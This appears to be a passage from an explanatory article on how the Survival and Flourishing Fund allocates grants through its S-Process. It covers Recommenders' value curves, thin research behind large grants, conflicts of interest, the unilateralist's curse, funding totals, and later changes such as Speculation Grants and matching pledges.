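Mowshowitz advised applicants to ask for a lot of money, as long as they could make a credible case for spending it. He thought the software rewarded this because, by default, the value of each extra dollar fell in a straight line to zero. If a Recommender believes that an organisation can use $200,000 and has no plans beyond that, and sets the line to reach zero there, the organisation will get less than it can use, because the last few dollars are worth almost nothing. If the organisation can describe some use for $400,000, even just not having to raise money next year, the line reaches zero at $400,000 instead, and the 200,000th dollar is worth half as much as the first.

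He regretted, for example, not directing more money to the Topos Institute, and blamed the default curve and the institute's modest request.

More accurate valuations would not solve this. Mowshowitz believed that the best organisations were orders of magnitude better than others, but nobody entered numbers that far apart. If the value of each extra dollar falls in a straight line to zero, an organisation whose first dollar is worth twice as much as a dollar elsewhere gets half of the most it could use, and one whose first dollar is worth a hundred times as much gets 99 percent. At valuations that high, the grant depends almost entirely on how much the Recommender thinks the organisation could spend.

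A Recommender could instead bend the curve so that money keeps its value almost up to the limit. Mowshowitz considered this a rather dishonest hack when someone does it to reach a grant size they already have in mind. But the bent curve is accurate for an organisation with a single $200,000 project, so part of the problem was that Recommenders stayed too close to the default curve. The later software should help because it accepts other falling curves, though Recommenders would still have to rely on applicants to tell them what more money could do.

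Mowshowitz also worried that a large grant gives an organisation a reason to expand faster than it should, because leaving the money in the bank may make it harder to raise more. The Recommenders told a few recipients not to feel obliged to spend quickly, but he did not know whether that would work.

### Large grants after little research

Several applicants received six- or seven-figure grants "with remarkably little backing those decisions up", in Mowshowitz's words. The group investigated only some of the organisations, and usually just one person did the investigating and didn't spend many hours on it. For the rest, Recommenders relied on what they already thought or on earlier funders' decisions, so an early mistake could be repeated in later grants. Mowshowitz lost his own notes on one applicant and suspected he had relied too much on other people's impressions as a result.

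The discussion of the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED) shows how the group used its limited time. ALLFED looks for cheap ways to feed people after a nuclear war. A critic had told ALLFED that it was miscalculating the risk of such a war by averaging a range of yearly probabilities and applying the average to every future year.

Suppose the yearly risk of war is equally likely to be 20 percent or 1 percent. The average is 10.5 percent, which gives a 67 percent chance of war over ten years. But ten years at 20 percent give an 89 percent chance and ten years at 1 percent give about 10 percent, so the right answer is the average of those two, about 49 percent. Each peaceful year is evidence that the risk was low, and using a fixed average leaves out that evidence.

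ALLFED's failure to correct the error bothered some Recommenders more than the error itself. Mowshowitz made his own estimate, found the grant still clearly worthwhile and applied a moderate penalty. The group gave ALLFED a lot of money, but probably substantially less than it would have otherwise. ALLFED at first replied that its model already accounted for the years without an accidental launch, so adjusting for them again would count them twice. After several hours on the phone with Mowshowitz, it revised the estimate.

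The discussion caught a mistake that a donor working alone could easily have missed. But the Recommenders spent much of their time on a number that did not determine the funding decision on ALLFED, and Mowshowitz thought they had not looked hard enough at whether its proposed foods would work.

Mowshowitz could not have doubled his own hours, and guessed that most of the other Recommenders couldn't have either. Tallinn would presumably have had even less time per applicant if he had studied them all himself. Mowshowitz proposed hiring people to research every applicant before the Recommenders began, to check facts and answer questions. One reader had long wanted funders to try this. Mowshowitz recognised that Recommenders might then give more weight to whatever the researchers found easy to assess.

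### Insiders and conflicts of interest

By Mowshowitz's count, more than half of the money in the 2021 round went to applicants whose application titles explicitly linked them to effective altruism. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. SFF is not formally part of it, and Mowshowitz does not consider himself a member.

He thought insiders had three advantages. They were more likely to hear about the round and know how to apply. Recommenders who knew them, or knew someone who did, could assess them quickly. And people who spoke the movement's language got the benefit of the doubt.

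Some of this preference for insiders is hard to avoid. A trusted colleague's opinion of an applicant is useful evidence, especially when the alternative is a few hours with an application form. The movement had also worked on existential risk for years, so a fund with that aim would send it a lot of money even if the Recommenders were perfectly fair. The share of money going to insiders therefore doesn't measure the Recommenders' bias. Testing for bias would require knowing which outsiders applied, or would have applied if they had heard of SFF.

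One reader objected to Mowshowitz calling parts of the movement "deeply, deeply wrong". Mowshowitz had also said that the movement compared well with the alternatives, but the reader thought the harsh words would overshadow this. Mowshowitz replied that someone can admire the National Football League and still think it handles concussions terribly.

The recusal rule covered closer ties. A Recommender with a conflict of interest could not direct money to the applicant and could join the discussion only to answer questions.

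The group barred Mowshowitz from funding Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, where he often wrote and where a close friend of his worked. He believed this cost Lightcone a decent amount of money, but on reflection he agreed with the decision. He also had to recuse himself from the Median Foundation's application, which he thought was clearly necessary. The rule prevents favouritism, but it also silences people who may know an applicant best. A Recommender's close friends lose a possible supporter under it, though acquaintances still benefit from being known.

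### When one supporter is enough

The S-Process can fund an organisation that everyone except one Recommender considers harmful. Mowshowitz connected this with the "unilateralist's curse", which arises when several people can each act alone, so the most optimistic of them decides for the group. If each of six Recommenders independently has a 10 percent chance of mistaking a harmful project for a good one, there is a 47 percent chance that at least one of them will.

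Mowshowitz thought this had happened once in his round. The group funded the AI Objectives Institute, and he was strongly opposed because he believed the institute wanted to use AI to enforce a political agenda. A co-founder replied that the institute was trying hard not to have one and had probably explained its work badly. Mowshowitz said its public statements clearly suggested an agenda, but offered to talk.

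Later Recommenders liked the institute better. In 2024 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $538,000 for it, with $419,000 of that from the Fairness Track and none from the Freedom Track, where Mowshowitz was one of three Recommenders. The 2024 grant makes a one-off misjudgement by a single person less likely, but it doesn't settle whether the institute's work is good.

In practice, the Recommenders had some influence on one another's decisions. Several organisations that a Recommender had wanted to fund received nothing after others argued that they were harmful. Mowshowitz also said a Recommender could issue an ultimatum in an extreme case. He believed someone would have done so if one particular applicant had been about to get money, but he wasn't sure it would have worked.

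There is also a case for letting the enthusiast decide. One reader argued that if humanity is on course to lose, it should take bets with more varied outcomes, and that most group procedures favor bets with less varied ones. Mowshowitz thinks society is too quick to stop people from acting.

He suggested letting Recommenders enter negative values, so that everyone could see who expected harm and decide how much weight to give that view. He had no formula for combining those values with the others. One person's minus five cannot cancel another's plus five, because Recommenders in the S-Process don't share a common scale. If they did, a Recommender could block a grant by exaggerating the harm.

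### The veto and what replaced it

The 2020 veto kept a grant off SFF's public list without stopping the grant itself. This let Recommenders avoid publicly endorsing a grant they opposed, but it gave the public an incomplete record.

The veto rule still applied when Mowshowitz's round began. He would have felt obliged to veto the grant to the AI Objectives Institute, because readers could take his silence for approval. He would have felt the same about two other applicants that nearly received money. Other Recommenders had similar concerns, and the group agreed unanimously to give up the veto. SFF could then publish the grants without implying that every Recommender supported all of them.

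By 2024 Recommenders could publicly disown a recommendation instead of vetoing it. SFF marks the recommendation with one asterisk, or two if at least two Recommenders object, but the marks don't reduce the grant. In 2025 it marked only two recommendations, $667,000 for the company Ovelle Bio (two asterisks) and $30,000 for Zig Zag Technology (one). This is better than the old veto for anyone tracking the grants, because readers can see both the grant and the disagreement.

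### From too much money to too little

Mowshowitz thought the 2021 round had too much money for the applicants it attracted. *the survival and flourishing fund grant applications open* (2021) had encouraged people to apply partly because SFF had a "relatively high acceptance rate". Mowshowitz thought an applicant mostly had to seem like a better use of the money than leaving it unspent, and that excellence helped less than one might expect.

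The curves help explain why. Suppose two organisations' first dollars are worth 10 and 5, and both curves are straight lines falling to zero. If a dollar elsewhere is worth only 1, the organisations get 90 and 80 percent of the most they could use. If money is scarce and a dollar elsewhere is worth 4, they get 60 and 20 percent. The better organisation's advantage is much larger when money is scarce.

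By 2025, SFF funds were, in Tallinn's words, "getting ridiculously contested", even though the rounds had grown and repeatedly exceeded SFF's estimates.

| Round | SFF's estimate | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 2021-H1 | $9–10 million | $9.8 million |
| 2021-H2 | $8–12 million | $9.6 million |
| 2022-H1 | $5–10 million | $8.1 million |
| 2022-H2 | $8 million | $10 million |
| 2023-H1 | $10 million | $21 million |
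| 2023-H2 | $9–21 million | $21.3 million |
| 2024 | $5–15 million | $19.9 million |
| 2025 | $10–20 million | $34.9 million |
| 2026 Main Round | $14–28 million | $63.6 million |

The 2023-H2 total includes $9.62 million from Lightspeed Grants, the separate programme that Habryka announced. The 2025 figure consists of $34.33 million in recommendations and $0.59 million that SFF had already paid out beyond what the Recommenders later supported. The 2025 round was about 80 percent larger than the two 2021 rounds combined. If money still became scarcer, there must have been many more good applicants, or Recommenders must have found more uses for money among the applicants they had.

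Mowshowitz attributed the surplus to fortunes made in cryptocurrency. The money could also shrink if AI companies lose value. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn's and Moskovitz's giving is heavily exposed to such a fall.

### What SFF has changed

Since 2021 SFF has added an earlier stage, in which Speculators chosen by Tallinn or an SFF adviser can approve a Speculation Grant before the Recommenders begin. An applicant needs a Speculation Grant to be sure of consideration, although a Recommender can also add an application directly. More than 95 percent of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received one. Most applicants without one were never evaluated, so this figure is not an acceptance rate.

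Early money helps organisations that can't wait six months or more for a full round. SFF later replenishes the Speculators' budgets, and the person describing the software says this gives Speculators an incentive to predict what Recommenders will like. So someone has usually looked at an application before the Recommenders see it, which partly addresses the complaint about time. But if Speculators try to guess conventional opinion, they may pass over the same outsiders.

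The guesses behind Speculation Grants can be far off. In 2024 a machine-ethics laboratory at the Australian National University received a $480,000 Speculation Grant, and the full process later recommended $32,000. Under SFF's rules, the larger amount stands.

The separate tracks, which began in 2024, are relevant to the problem of insiders because one of them, the Fairness Track, seems to have reached organisations that the usual route missed. In that year's table, eight of the organisations that received money from the track have no Speculation Grant listed, including groups at Brown, Berkeley, Vanderbilt and the University of Rhode Island. These eight received about 83 percent of the track's money.

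The Fairness Track remained a small part of the total. In 2025 its Recommenders directed $1.8 million, less than SFF had planned, while Freedom Track Recommenders directed $13.99 million, far more than the estimated $2 million to $4 million. At least $2.2 million of the Freedom Track's money went to applicants who had not asked to be considered under that theme. Each track had only three Recommenders, so these figures may depend more on who took part than on the theme.

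The Synthetic Mean Recommender, a simulated participant that averages everyone's curves, partly addresses the objection that a single enthusiast decides what gets funded. It directed $3.58 million in 2025, about 10 percent of the recommendations, but a real Recommender can still fund something the others oppose.

Matching pledges address the shortage of money. An applicant can choose to receive part of its recommended funding only if other donors contribute, and the software then evaluates it more favorably because the pledge should bring in outside money. Tallinn wanted applicants to raise funds more widely, and SFF also hoped to make them less dependent on the S-Process. In 2025 matching pledges came to $9.7 million, 28 percent of the total recommended. The Centre for the Governance of AI had to raise almost $2.8 million elsewhere to claim its full $696,000.

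The pledges also test whether an organisation can persuade anyone outside SFF that it needs the money. That should discourage inflated requests, but the test is easier for organisations that already know wealthy donors.

In 2026 SFF announced separate rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, each with its own Recommenders and an estimated $2 million to $4 million. It wanted to support work that earlier rounds might have missed, and planned to announce the results by the end of November. Mowshowitz had said that he would have considered any animal charity irrelevant to the 2021 round, so the new rounds widen what SFF will consider.

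### How outsiders rate SFF

*An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders (with recommendations)* rates SFF above most of the other funders it covers and sums it up as "Great job overall". The reviewer thinks SFF and Lightspeed Grants fund most of the work that looks really useful, and admires how the S-Process uses skilled people's time. The reviewer had helped projects that received money from some of the funders reviewed, but also criticised several funders that supported friends.

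The reviewer's main complaint was about how the process treats individual researchers. The application is long, and a Recommender would have to read a lot of technical work to judge dozens of people seeking small grants. The person who works with the software replied that about four individuals had received funding in the latest round, and that Speculation Grants already draw on the opinions of people other than Recommenders. The reviewer liked those grants but noted that applicants must still fill out the full form. Other people had complained to the reviewer about late announcements.

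The review judges SFF by how promising its grants look, which it describes as an admittedly weak test. A venture investor eventually learns which companies made money, but in AI safety the result that matters is whether advanced AI turns out well, and that will be known too late to help anyone choose better grants.

Lightcone Infrastructure has since built its own platform and completed a first round of grants. Its site, Lightcone Commons, cites its work with Critch and with the company that develops SFF's software. Funders can rely on evaluators and split the cost of projects that several of them like, as in the S-Process variant Habryka described in 2023. They do not have to commit money in advance.
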